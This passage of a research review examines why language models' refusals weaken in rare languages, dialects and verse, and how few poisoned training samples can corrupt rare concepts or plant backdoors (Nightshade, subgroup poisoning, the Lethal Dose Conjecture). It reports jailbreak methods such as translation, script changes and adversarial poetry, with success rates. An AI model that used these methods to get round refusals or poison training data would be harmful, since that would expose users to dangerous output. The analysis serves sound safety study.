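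In the first three tiers, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even in languages where the models often complied. The activations contained enough information to identify the harm, but the models did not use it to refuse. The researchers call this *subthreshold activation*, and it corresponds to Language A in the toy example.

In tier 4, the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell towards 0.5 in the late layers, and harmful and harmless requests in Guaraní hardly separated at any layer. This is the second failure, in which the representation of harm itself collapses, as in Language B.

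The researchers also measured the angles between the directions that mark harm in English and those in other languages, where 0° means the directions coincide and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angles were 40° to 65° for tier 1 languages and 85° to 90° for tier 4 languages. A model may therefore represent harm in a rare language along directions that add little to the score on the English refusal direction.

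The evidence for this account is correlational, as Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge. When the researchers classified the failures layer by layer, most were a mixture of the two types, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weak. If harm signals produce refusal signals, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. That was true for Qwen (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation was −0.68 for Llama and −0.79 for Aya, which fits the account poorly.

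### Does the representation of harm really collapse?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found much less evidence of collapse. They computed a harm direction from ten high-resource languages and applied it to 13 others in three models. Even in the rarest languages, including Yoruba, harmful requests scored higher on this direction than harmless ones far more often than chance. But harmful requests scored lower than they did in common languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and rarer languages needed more of it.

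Aziz and colleagues' test may have been easier than the one in *Minionese*. They took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. These differ from the harmful requests in topic and style as well as harm, so a classifier could use topic and style to tell them apart. In *Minionese*, each harmless request differs from its harmful partner by only a few words, so a model needs a more precise grasp of the language to tell them apart. This could explain why harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba look separable in Aziz and colleagues' study but not in *Minionese*.

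Aziz and colleagues also found failures that a weak signal does not explain. They built a classifier that adds the harm direction whenever it labels a request as harmful. For Qwen in Amharic, it correctly labelled 84% of the harmful requests, but Qwen still did not refuse most of these (52% of all the harmful requests), even with the direction added. For Gemma, almost all the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed.

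In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major languages of India. Midway through the model, the harm directions in English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. But the signal was at least 1.5 times as strong in English as in the Indian languages.

When the researchers added the harm direction at every step of writing an answer, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the signal and observed the effect.

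Sarvam passes each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, called experts. The experts whose use tracked harm in English overlapped substantially with those in the Indian languages midway through the model, but hardly at all near the output. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this late divergence may be why refusals fail in one language and not another. Since Sarvam's developers built it for these languages, scarcity of text is a less obvious cause here than it is for Yoruba.

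### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal direction reappears in four African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each with local wording and references. For each language, the researchers computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests and compared it with the English one:

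Retained signal = 100 × (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

In the toy example, Language A retains 64% of the English signal and Language B retains 2%. A negative value means that harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average.

The researchers report this measure for 12 combinations of model and language, using models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. For the direct translations, the retained signal was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The localized versions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references do not seem to be the main problem.

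Low retention shows that the models do not represent harm in these languages the way they do in English, but they may still represent it along a different direction. Oppong and colleagues argue that models often understand the request but fail to connect it to a refusal, citing a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. But native speakers also found repetition, invented content and unexpected switches of language in the models' answers, so in many cases the model may not have understood the request.

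Oppong and colleagues measured a retained signal of −1% for Swahili in a Qwen model, which also conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless Swahili requests were separable in Qwen. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the conflict, since one team used layer 15 and the other layer 16. But the teams used different requests, and Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten pooled languages, while Oppong and colleagues used only English.

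### Shared safety neurons

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied what languages share at the level of individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's importance by switching it off and measuring how much the model's output changed. For each language, they defined safety neurons as those among the most important 3% for harmful requests but not among the most important 3% for ordinary requests. The safety neurons a language has in common with English are its *shared safety neurons*, which make up less than 0.3% of the total. Languages with more shared safety neurons tended to have lower attack success rates.

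Switching off the shared neurons raised the average attack success rate outside English from 18% to 28% in Qwen3 8B, and from 34% to 41% in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusals in other languages.

The safety neurons shared with English contribute less than the paper claims, however. Zhang, Xie and colleagues write that other languages rely strictly on these neurons. Switching off only the shared neurons raised the rate by 9 points in Qwen and 6 in Llama, while switching off all of a language's safety neurons raised it by 26 points in Qwen and 37 in Llama. The comparison is rough because the larger figures include English, but the gap suggests that neurons not shared with English matter too.

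Defining shared neurons by their overlap with English also assumes that English is central to the system. *Safety Kernel* (2026) avoids this assumption by identifying safety neurons separately in each language and keeping those common to all of them. It still found a shared set that affects safety across languages.

### Rarity and its rivals

Swahili is the most obvious exception in *Minionese*. Qwen complied with 96% of the plain Swahili requests and Aya with 95%, far more than expected for a tier 3 language. Harmful and harmless requests were also less distinct from each other in Swahili than in the other tier 3 languages. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that a model can become fluent in a language without becoming safe in it.

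Swahili may also be in the wrong tier, since Aziz and colleagues put it in their lowest group, for languages that each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Refusals in Swahili are also not weak in every model. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili, more than in any of the other five rare languages. Oppong and colleagues found that Llama's refusals were better in Swahili than in Twi, Hausa or Amharic.

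Changing the script produced a different kind of exception in *Minionese*. It made models much more likely to comply in several common languages not normally written in Latin letters, but had almost no success in several rare languages that are. In all three models, success was more closely related to a language's usual script than to how common the language was.

The low rates are puzzling because changing the script should make little difference to a language already written in Latin letters. The models had often complied with plain translations into the same languages, so the conversion or the scoring may have affected the result. The high rates are easier to explain, and rarity may still account for them. Text in a common language but an unusual script is itself rare in training data, even though counts by language do not show it.

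Tajik, for example, is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, but its speakers write it in Cyrillic. Ivanova's Qwen model complied with 92% of the harmful requests in Tajik. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, a smaller Qwen model refused 67% of the harmful requests in Persian. Refusals in Persian do not seem to carry over to Tajik, perhaps because the written forms share few tokens.

For plain translations in the usual script, rarity predicts refusals much better than script does. The table averages Aziz and colleagues' results over their three models.

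| Share of Common Crawl | Harmful requests refused, Latin script | Harmful requests refused, other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 90% (7 languages) | 83% (3 languages) |
| 0.1% to 1% | No languages tested | 79% (7 languages) |
| Below 0.1% | 46% (2 languages) | 43% (4 languages) |

Amharic had the lowest refusal rate of all 23 languages, at 29%, and its script may be part of the reason. Oppong and colleagues found that models split Amharic into many small tokens, which probably distorts the activations before the model reaches any step related to refusal.

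Similarity between languages may also matter. Ivanova found that Belarusian, which is close to Russian, behaved much more like English than Bashkir or Tajik did. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text, found that German safety neurons transferred better to French and Spanish than Chinese safety neurons did. A rare language that is closely related to a common one might therefore be safer than its share of pages suggests.

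The most serious alternative to rarity as an explanation is missing safety training in some languages. The sharp change between tiers 2 and 3 in *Minionese* does not match the languages' shares of web pages well, since Turkish, in tier 3, has about twice the share of Arabic, in tier 2. The change may therefore partly reflect which languages developers covered in safety training. Llama's results in the tests by Aziz and colleagues also don't follow page share. It refused 71% of harmful requests in Thai but only 57% in Japanese, which is much more common on the web.

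Oppong and colleagues could not separate the two causes. Ideally, they would have compared their four languages with a moderately common language that had received safety training, but they found no suitable model of that size.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Llama's English safety neurons on translated refusals in several languages but left out Bengali. The attack success rate in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one test set and from 73% to 15% on another. The training added no Bengali text, so a shortage of Bengali in pretraining cannot have been the main obstacle. The result might not hold for a much rarer language such as Guaraní, where the model may have little representation of harm to build on.

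## Safety behaviour in minority dialects, niche topics and unusual styles

The effect of rarity is easier to isolate by comparing dialects of one language than by comparing languages, because dialects share much of their grammar and vocabulary but can differ greatly in how much text exists. Some models comply with harmful requests more often in Moroccan Arabic than in standard Arabic, as they should if rarity alone weakened refusals, but the difference is usually only a few percentage points. Rewriting a request as a poem seems to have a much larger effect, even though pretraining data contain plenty of poetry.

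### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed an explanation that fits this contrast, which they call *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model learns to follow many kinds of request that it never learns to refuse. Their main example was encoded text. Large models learn to read common encodings during pretraining, but developers are unlikely to have included encoded requests in safety training. GPT-4 answered harmful requests written in one such encoding.

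The hypothesis predicts that, among inputs missing from safety training, harmful answers are most likely where pretraining data are plentiful, because the model interprets those requests most accurately. The 2023 results for GPT-4 are consistent with this. It complied with harmful requests much more often in Zulu than in Guarani, where most of its answers were unclear.

The hypothesis is hard to test because developers rarely publish their safety data. Researchers usually have to guess that an input is missing from it, and they can easily fall into circular reasoning by treating a successful jailbreak as proof that the input was missing. Wei and colleagues also describe a second cause of jailbreaks, *competing objectives*, in which a request makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. This can happen in ordinary English, so a jailbreak in an unusual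 style may succeed for reasons other than the style.

Wei and colleagues warn that the mismatch could worsen as models get larger unless developers also broaden safety training. The small gaps between languages in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that such a mismatch can shrink as models improve.

### Harmful requests in dialect

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 8,270 harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and in five regional dialects. An AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, translated the requests into the dialects. Three of the models in the table specialize in Arabic, while Qwen 3.8 is a general multilingual model. The attack success rates are averages over 11 categories of harm, weighted equally.

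| Model | Standard Arabic | Five dialects, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4% | 5.8% to 8.3% |
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4% | 12.5% to 13.6% |
| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5% | 24.1% to 26.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% |

Fanar, Karnak and Qwen complied more often in dialect, while ALLaM's average change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These differences are small compared with the 48-point gap between English and Bengali that Atil and colleagues found for the smaller Llama.

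More than half of Qwen's average increase came from the intellectual property category, where its rate of unsafe responses rose from 3% in standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. In other categories, the models moved in opposite directions. For example, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, ALLaM's rate fell from 19.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 11.4% in the dialects, while Karnak's rose from 43% to between 50% and 59%. Dialect text is scarce for every developer, so scarcity alone cannot explain why ALLaM became safer on these requests and Karnak less safe.

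The results also depend on the automatic judge. The table uses Qwen3Guard and counts answers it labelled "controversial" as unsafe. With another judge, PolyGuard, Qwen scored as slightly safer in Moroccan than in standard Arabic. But PolyGuard is much less reliable, since it flagged only 6.7% of the answers that human annotators considered unsafe.

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, on 500 harmful requests that native speakers wrote in standard Arabic and five dialects. The models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 4.6% of the requests. These rates combine all six varieties, so they don't show whether the models are less safe in any one dialect. They are probably too low, because the judge agreed with a human annotator on only 78% of answers and tended to miss unsafe ones.

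Zaghouani and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.85 for Moroccan Arabic and at least 0.95 for every other variety. The dataset contained more Moroccan examples than Egyptian, Palestinian or Algerian ones, so a shortage of safety examples does not explain the lower Moroccan score. The researchers suggest that Moroccan and neighbouring dialects were too rare in pretraining. The Algerian results only partly support this. The classifier scored 0.95 when separating harmful Algerian requests from harmless ones, but when identifying the type of harm it scored 0.80 for Algerian, 0.92 for Egyptian and 0.69 for Moroccan.

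In Chinese, dialect wording alone had little effect on whether harmful requests succeeded. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, sent 50 such requests to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Plain translations into Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese succeeded 0% to 8% of the time (at most four requests), compared with 2% to 6% in Mandarin and at most 2% in English.

Xu then added an automated attack that rewrites the requests. It succeeded at least 98% of the time, whether the final text was in a dialect or in Mandarin, and a version without Chinese cultural references worked equally well in English. A second judge put the overall success rate lower, at 89%, but the comparison still shows that a dialect can look dangerous when the same automated attack would have worked without it.

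Haq and Saldías (2026) do not establish the "dialect jailbreak" that they report in *Dialect vs Demographics* for African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. These subjects are sensitive, but the requests were not harmful. The large drop in refusals for dialect users was relative to users who stated their race or nationality in standard English.

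Gemma 3, the only one of the two models that ever refused, failed to complete about 5% of the prompts in African American English, under 1% in Singlish and 4% in standard English that stated no identity. Nearly all these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 of the 1,743 failures in the whole experiment were explicit refusals. Only the instruction was in dialect, and its wording was the same for every prompt, so the low Singlish rate may reflect one phrase that happened to make the task clearer.

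### Incomprehension can look like safety

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. In Pidgin, models that refused more often almost always gave harmful answers less often (a correlation of −0.97). The relationship was similar in English (−0.84) but much weaker in Yoruba (−0.41). Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused none of the Yoruba requests. When models gave few harmful answers in Yoruba, it was often because they understood the language poorly.

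A moderately rare dialect that a model understands could therefore appear less safe than a very rare language. Training a model on a language does not guarantee comprehension. Aya 101's training explicitly included Yoruba, but the model still understood it poorly.

### Biased judgements about dialect speakers

A model may understand a dialect and refuse harmful requests in it, but still judge its speakers unfairly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the *matched guise* technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann's team replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets in African American English and standard American English. In one version, each pair of tweets had the same meaning.

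The researchers placed each text *t* in a prompt such as "a person who says *t* tends to be" and measured the probability that the model would continue with a given adjective, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race, so a difference within a matched pair had to come from the dialect. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The adjectives that models linked to African American English were more negative than those in any recorded survey of American stereotypes about African Americans, going back to 1933. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When sentencing defendants convicted of murder to either death or life imprisonment, they chose death for 27.7% of those who used African American English and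 22.8% of those who used standard English.

Training on human preferences improved what models said about African Americans as a named group, but not their judgements of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received such training, and rated the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For the named group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it changed from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not statistically significant. They point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects. This resembles mismatched generalization, because training improved the model's response to the group's name but not to its way of writing.

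Scarcity of text does not explain the bias well, because larger models processed African American English better but showed more of this covert prejudice. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and deliberately distorted text, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not explain the results.

The bias persists in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the content of 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English less favourably, and the gap grew when they rated both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Training Llama to give both versions the same score reduced the bias for some traits, but the improvement did not consistently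 carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found bias against writers of seven German dialects in all ten models they tested, including GPT-5 Mini. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, consistently gave dialect writers jobs that need less education. The bias was stronger when the prompt said that someone wrote in a dialect but included no dialect text. Rare wording cannot be the cause in that case, so the models have more likely learned stereotypes from what people write about dialect speakers.

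Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, come closest to measuring rarity. They tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, asking about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, they computed

q = log P(adjective | dialect version) − log P(adjective | standard American version)

with an adjustment for the adjective's length. If q is 0.154, the adjective is e^0.154 = 1.17 times as likely after the dialect version, an increase of 17%. The table gives the average q for negative adjectives, along with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and tends to be higher for unfamiliar writing.

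| Variety | Perplexity | Average q for negative adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | −0.167 |
| Standard American English | 71 | 0 (by definition) |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | +0.123 |
| African American English | 243 | +0.154 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.92, but four varieties are too few to rule out chance (*p* is about 0.08), so this is only weak evidence that unfamiliar varieties attract more bias. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of rarity here, because the African American English came from real tweets while an AI model wrote the Nigerian versions. The effects were small. A trivial detail, such as liking red or blue, shifted the adjectives only modestly less than dialect did.

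The adjectives suggest that the models penalise the two high-perplexity varieties for different reasons. For African American English, negative adjectives became more likely and positive ones less likely, which is consistent with prejudice. For Nigerian Pidgin, both kinds became more likely, and "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount. Abdullah and Orji suggest that this may be because the models have difficulty processing Pidgin. Some of the apparent penalty for Pidgin may therefore come from poor comprehension rather than prejudice, although "corrupt" and "foreign" also rose sharply, which fits a stereotype.

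### Poems and folktales

Unusual styles test mismatched generalization better than dialects do, because a style can be common in pretraining and still be an unusual way to make a harmful request. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with harmful requests written in verse. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and automatically converted ones about 43%. Against some developers' models, hand-written poems succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) reports an increase over prose of up to 18 times and cites follow-up work in which folktales succeeded slightly more often than poems.

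These rates are much higher than the 0% to 8% that Xu found for plain translations into Chinese dialects. The studies used different requests, models and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But its direction fits the hypothesis, since pretraining data contains a lot of verse and safety training probably includes few harmful requests in verse.

Turning a request into a poem changes its style, but it may also hide the harm behind metaphor or present the task as creative writing. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* separated the poems' sound, vocabulary, sentence structure, layout and meaning, and found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for an attack to succeed. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the poetry results mainly to mismatched generalization, with competing objectives probably contributing too. Measuring how refusals change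 as developers add harmful requests in verse to safety training would help separate the two explanations.

### Niche topics

The evidence on niche topics is much weaker. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks, states that safety training is limited in "long-tail" domains, but its example is encoded text rather than an obscure subject. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the concept of mismatched generalization by classifying the domains of language that training covers, but this does not show whether refusals weaken as a topic becomes rarer.

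SalamahBench shows that compliance varies greatly by subject. In standard Arabic, Karnak complied with 63% of requests involving intellectual property and 7% of those involving hate speech. Intellectual property is not an obscure subject, so the difference more likely reflects what developers train models to refuse and how easily a model can recognize the harm than how rare the subject is. None of the studies discussed here counted how often a topic appears in pretraining or safety data.

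Such a count is possible for models with public training data. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to trivia questions. Testers could similarly count the clean documents about well-known and little-known medicines, then ask a model to write false health claims about each medicine. The type of harm would stay the same while the number of clean documents varied. If the model refused only when the medicine was well known, this would suggest that safety training is also weaker on rare topics. Testers would also have to check whether the model could correctly state what each medicine is for, since it might comply only because it failed to identify a claim as false.

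## How poisoned samples compete with clean ones on the same subject

The poisoning claim assumes that poisoned examples mainly have to outweigh clean examples of the same subject, and that the rest of the training data hardly matters. Experiments on image generators and classifiers mostly support this. They also show that one poisoned example can have as much effect as many clean ones, and that a target with few clean examples is not always easy to poison.

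### A simple average

Suppose a training set contains *n* clean examples that give one answer about a subject and *m* poisoned examples that give another. If the model simply averaged them, the poisoned answer would receive a weight of

m / (m + n)

With 25 poisoned and 100 clean examples, the weight is 20%, but with 10,000 clean examples it falls to 0.25%. Adding a billion documents about other subjects would lower the poison rate but leave this weight unchanged, because the formula does not include the size of the whole dataset.

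Suppose a subject has *n* clean examples and *m* poisoned ones. A model that always gave the more common answer would switch to the poisoned answer when *m* exceeded *n*. In practice, a poisoned example may have more influence than a clean one. If each counts as much as *w* clean examples, the poisoned answer's share of the total weight is *wm* / (*wm* + *n*), and the model switches when *m* exceeds *n*/*w*. The attacker then needs fewer examples, but the number still grows in proportion to the clean count.

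If a trigger appears in no clean text, *n* is zero, and the formula does not imply that the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the dataset. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the number needed for one kind of backdoor was nearly constant.

### Nightshade

In 2023, Shan and colleagues tested this idea on image generators, which learn from pictures paired with captions. Earlier attacks on other kinds of model required poisoning 5% to 20% of the training data, which would be millions of pictures for a large image generator.

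Any single concept accounts for only a small part of the data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions, or 0.04% of the total. Even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1%. Even when related concepts were counted as well, more than 92% of concepts each had less than 0.2% of the data.

The attacks made a model draw the wrong thing, such as a cat when a user asked for a dog. The researchers targeted 121 objects and art styles, starting with a model they trained from scratch on one million pairs of pictures and captions. The average concept had 2,260 clean pairs, including those for related concepts. The table shows the results of a simple attack that used mismatched pictures and captions. Its third column is calculated from the average of 2,260.

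| Poisoned pairs | Share of all training data | Share of data on the concept | Success (automatic classifier) | Success (human raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 18% | 77% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 31% | 92% | 98% |

If the majority of pairs had determined what the model learned, the attacker would have needed more than 2,260 poisoned pairs. Since 500 usually worked, each one must have counted for at least four or five clean pairs. Shan and colleagues' explanation is that clean pictures of dogs vary widely in composition and captions, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, while poisoned pairs that all point to the same wrong answer reinforce one another.

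Nightshade, an optimized version of the attack, needed only about 100 pairs. The researchers then added clean pictures related to the target concepts and measured how many poisoned pairs Nightshade needed for a 90% success rate. The number of poisoned pairs grew linearly with the number of clean pictures and averaged 2% of it. Because the concepts stayed the same while the clean count changed, this is strong evidence, at least for images, that concepts with less clean data take fewer poisoned samples to corrupt.

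If an attack needs poisoned pairs equal to 2% of the clean ones, a concept with 2,260 clean pairs would need about 45 poisoned pairs, and a concept with ten times as many clean pairs would need about 450. The estimate of 45 is probably too low, since 50 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of only 70% to 80% in the main experiments. The number needed may be a fixed minimum plus an amount that grows with the number of clean pairs.

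Shan and colleagues compared 15 objects of differing rarity and found that the simple attack worked better on the rarer ones. Its success was closely related to the number of clean pictures of the object and related concepts, but only weakly related to how often the object's name appeared in captions. Clean pictures of puppies therefore seem to help protect the concept "dog" from poisoning.

Poison spreads between related concepts. When 100 Nightshade pairs targeted one concept, the success rate was 85% for that concept, 76% for its closest neighbours and 5% for distant concepts. But separate attacks on 250 concepts, with 100 pairs each, also worsened the model's pictures of unrelated things.

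### Why large pretrained models still fell

Shan and colleagues also attacked three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, that had already learned each target concept from an average of 986,000 clean pairs. At a 2% poisoning rate, an attacker would need almost 20,000 poisoned pairs, but about 100 optimized ones were enough. The simple attack reached a success rate of 85% with 750 poisoned pairs.

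The likely reason is that the poison did not compete directly with those 986,000 pairs, because the researchers placed it in an update, in which an existing model trains further on new data. The update contained 100,000 clean pairs according to the main text, or 50,000 according to the appendix. If a typical concept had the same share of the update as of the original 600 million pairs, about 0.16%, an update of 100,000 would contain only about 160 clean pairs related to it, so 100 optimized poison pairs would be a large number by comparison.

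Pretraining still made the concepts harder to corrupt, but much less so than if all 986,000 pairs had been part of the update. In the model trained from scratch, the simple attack usually succeeded with one poisoned pair for every four or five clean ones. In the update, the attack used more than four poisoned pairs for every clean one, if the estimate of 160 is right.

The same estimate helps explain why the damage lasted. After poisoning Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 optimized pairs, the researchers trained it on another 200,000 clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. If 0.16% of those clean pairs were related to the poisoned concept, there would be only about 330 of them.

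The number of clean samples on a subject matters most in the training stage that the attacker can reach. A subject that is common in pretraining may be rare in a small update, so an attacker who can poison that update may need very few examples.

### Poisoning one subgroup

Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, allow a more direct comparison of poisoned and clean counts. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues studied attacks that make a classifier fail on one subgroup of inputs while it keeps working on the rest. They set the number of poisoned examples as a multiple of the number of clean examples in the subgroup, so a ratio of 1 means equal numbers of each.

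The researchers grouped similar inputs into clusters and added mislabeled examples to one cluster at a time. The table shows the average increase in the larger models' error, in percentage points, for the five most damaged clusters in each task.

| Task | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in photographs | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Classifying faces by gender | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
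| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

Damage increased more gradually with the ratio of poisoned to clean samples than a strict majority rule would predict, and no subgroup's accuracy fell to zero. Under that rule, a ratio of 0.5 would cause no damage and a ratio of 2 would cause complete failure. The simple average is still roughly right about the scale, because the attacks did most of their damage when the poisoned and clean counts were similar. In the worst case, 126 poisoned images in a training set of 25,000 raised the error on one group of photographs by 74 points. Accuracy on other inputs fell by only one to three points in the image tasks.

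The table covers only the most damaged clusters, so typical subgroups were harder to attack. Dividing the data into 50, 100, 200 or 400 clusters made little difference to the results. This is consistent with damage depending on the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, in which case larger and smaller clusters should suffer similar damage at the same ratio.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, when a learner decides each subgroup's answer using only examples from that subgroup, an attack needs fewer than 2*Np* poisoned examples to succeed with high probability. Here *N* is the number of training examples and *p* is the fraction in the smallest subgroup. That subgroup has about *Np* clean examples on average, and the factor of two allows for the chance that it has more. If it makes up 0.1% of a million examples, the attack needs fewer than 2,000 poisoned ones.

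An attacker who can change existing examples needs about half as many poisoned examples as one who can only add new ones, because each change also removes a clean example. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to an attacker who flips labels. A learner that adopts the most common label in a subgroup will give the wrong answer once more than half of the labels there are wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) reaches a matching result for learners that make as few errors as possible on their training data. An attacker who poisons slightly more than 0.5% of the data can force some of these learners to be wrong on at least 1% of all inputs.

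Real models do not treat subgroups as completely separate, but larger ones may come closer to doing so. In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, Gupta and colleagues found that models with more parameters were more vulnerable to subgroup attacks. They attribute this to memorization. A large model can learn a separate answer for a small group, while a small model has to rely more on patterns that many groups share.

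However, attacks on the smaller subgroups that people would recognize, rather than clusters found by an algorithm, often had little effect on the models, which goes against the simplest version of the poisoning claim. A model may represent members of such a group quite differently from one another, so poison aimed at some of them may not affect the others.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The experiments above used particular attacks on particular models, but Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison even the best possible defence could withstand. Let *s* be the number of randomly drawn clean examples that even the best learner needs to reliably predict the right answer for a given input. The conjecture is that, with a training set of *N* examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant times *N/s* poisoned ones, where the constant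 does not depend on *N* or *s*.

For example, suppose a learner needs s = 500 examples and the training set has N = 50,000, so N/s is 100. If an attacker poisons 100 examples, a random sample of 500 will contain one of them on average. Even the smallest sample sufficient to learn the task is therefore likely to include some poison.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in several simplified cases but not in general. They assumed a strong attacker who knows what the clean data look like and can delete examples as well as add them. Someone who can only publish web pages may need more poison than the conjecture suggests.

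A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation can come within a constant factor of the limit. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and takes a majority vote. Suppose 80 of 100 models give the right answer and 20 give the same wrong one. To change the result, an attacker would have to switch about 30 votes, which takes at least 30 poisoned examples because each added example affects only one model. Wang and colleagues helped the individual models learn from less data, which let them divide the data into more parts. The defence then tolerated about twice as much poison on one image dataset and more than three times as much on another, with similar accuracy.

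Wang and colleagues do not apply the conjecture to rare regions, but a rough rule for them follows from one extra assumption. Suppose a region makes up a fraction *p* of the data, and a learner needs *c* clean examples from that region because examples from elsewhere do not help. It would have to draw about c/p random examples to get *c* from the region, so *s* is about c/p. The tolerance is then

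N / (c/p) = Np/c

Np is the expected clean count *n*, so the tolerance is about n/c. This estimate is inferred from the conjecture, and Wang and colleagues did not prove it. It agrees with one case they did prove, in which a learner has to memorize many unrelated, equally common facts. One clean example is enough to learn each fact, so *c* is 1 and the tolerance is about Np.

Suppose a dataset of one billion documents has a million about a famous company and a thousand about an obscure one, and a learner needs ten documents to get a fact about either company right. Ignoring the constant factor, the tolerance is about 100,000 poisoned documents for the famous company and 100 for the obscure one. Adding another billion documents about other subjects would double *N* but halve *p*, so neither tolerance would change.

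Examples from other regions often help, although the formula assumes they don't. If a model can use what it learned from Russian text to interpret Belarusian, it needs fewer Belarusian examples, and the region can tolerate more poison than the formula predicts. But Nightshade's effects spread to neighbouring concepts, which suggests that poison in one region can also affect related ones.

Rare regions also benefit less from defences that split the training data into parts, train a model on each and take a vote. If only ten documents discuss a subject and the developer splits the data into 100 parts, at least 90 parts will contain none of them. Most of the votes would then be guesses, and the right answer would have little or no lead over the wrong one.

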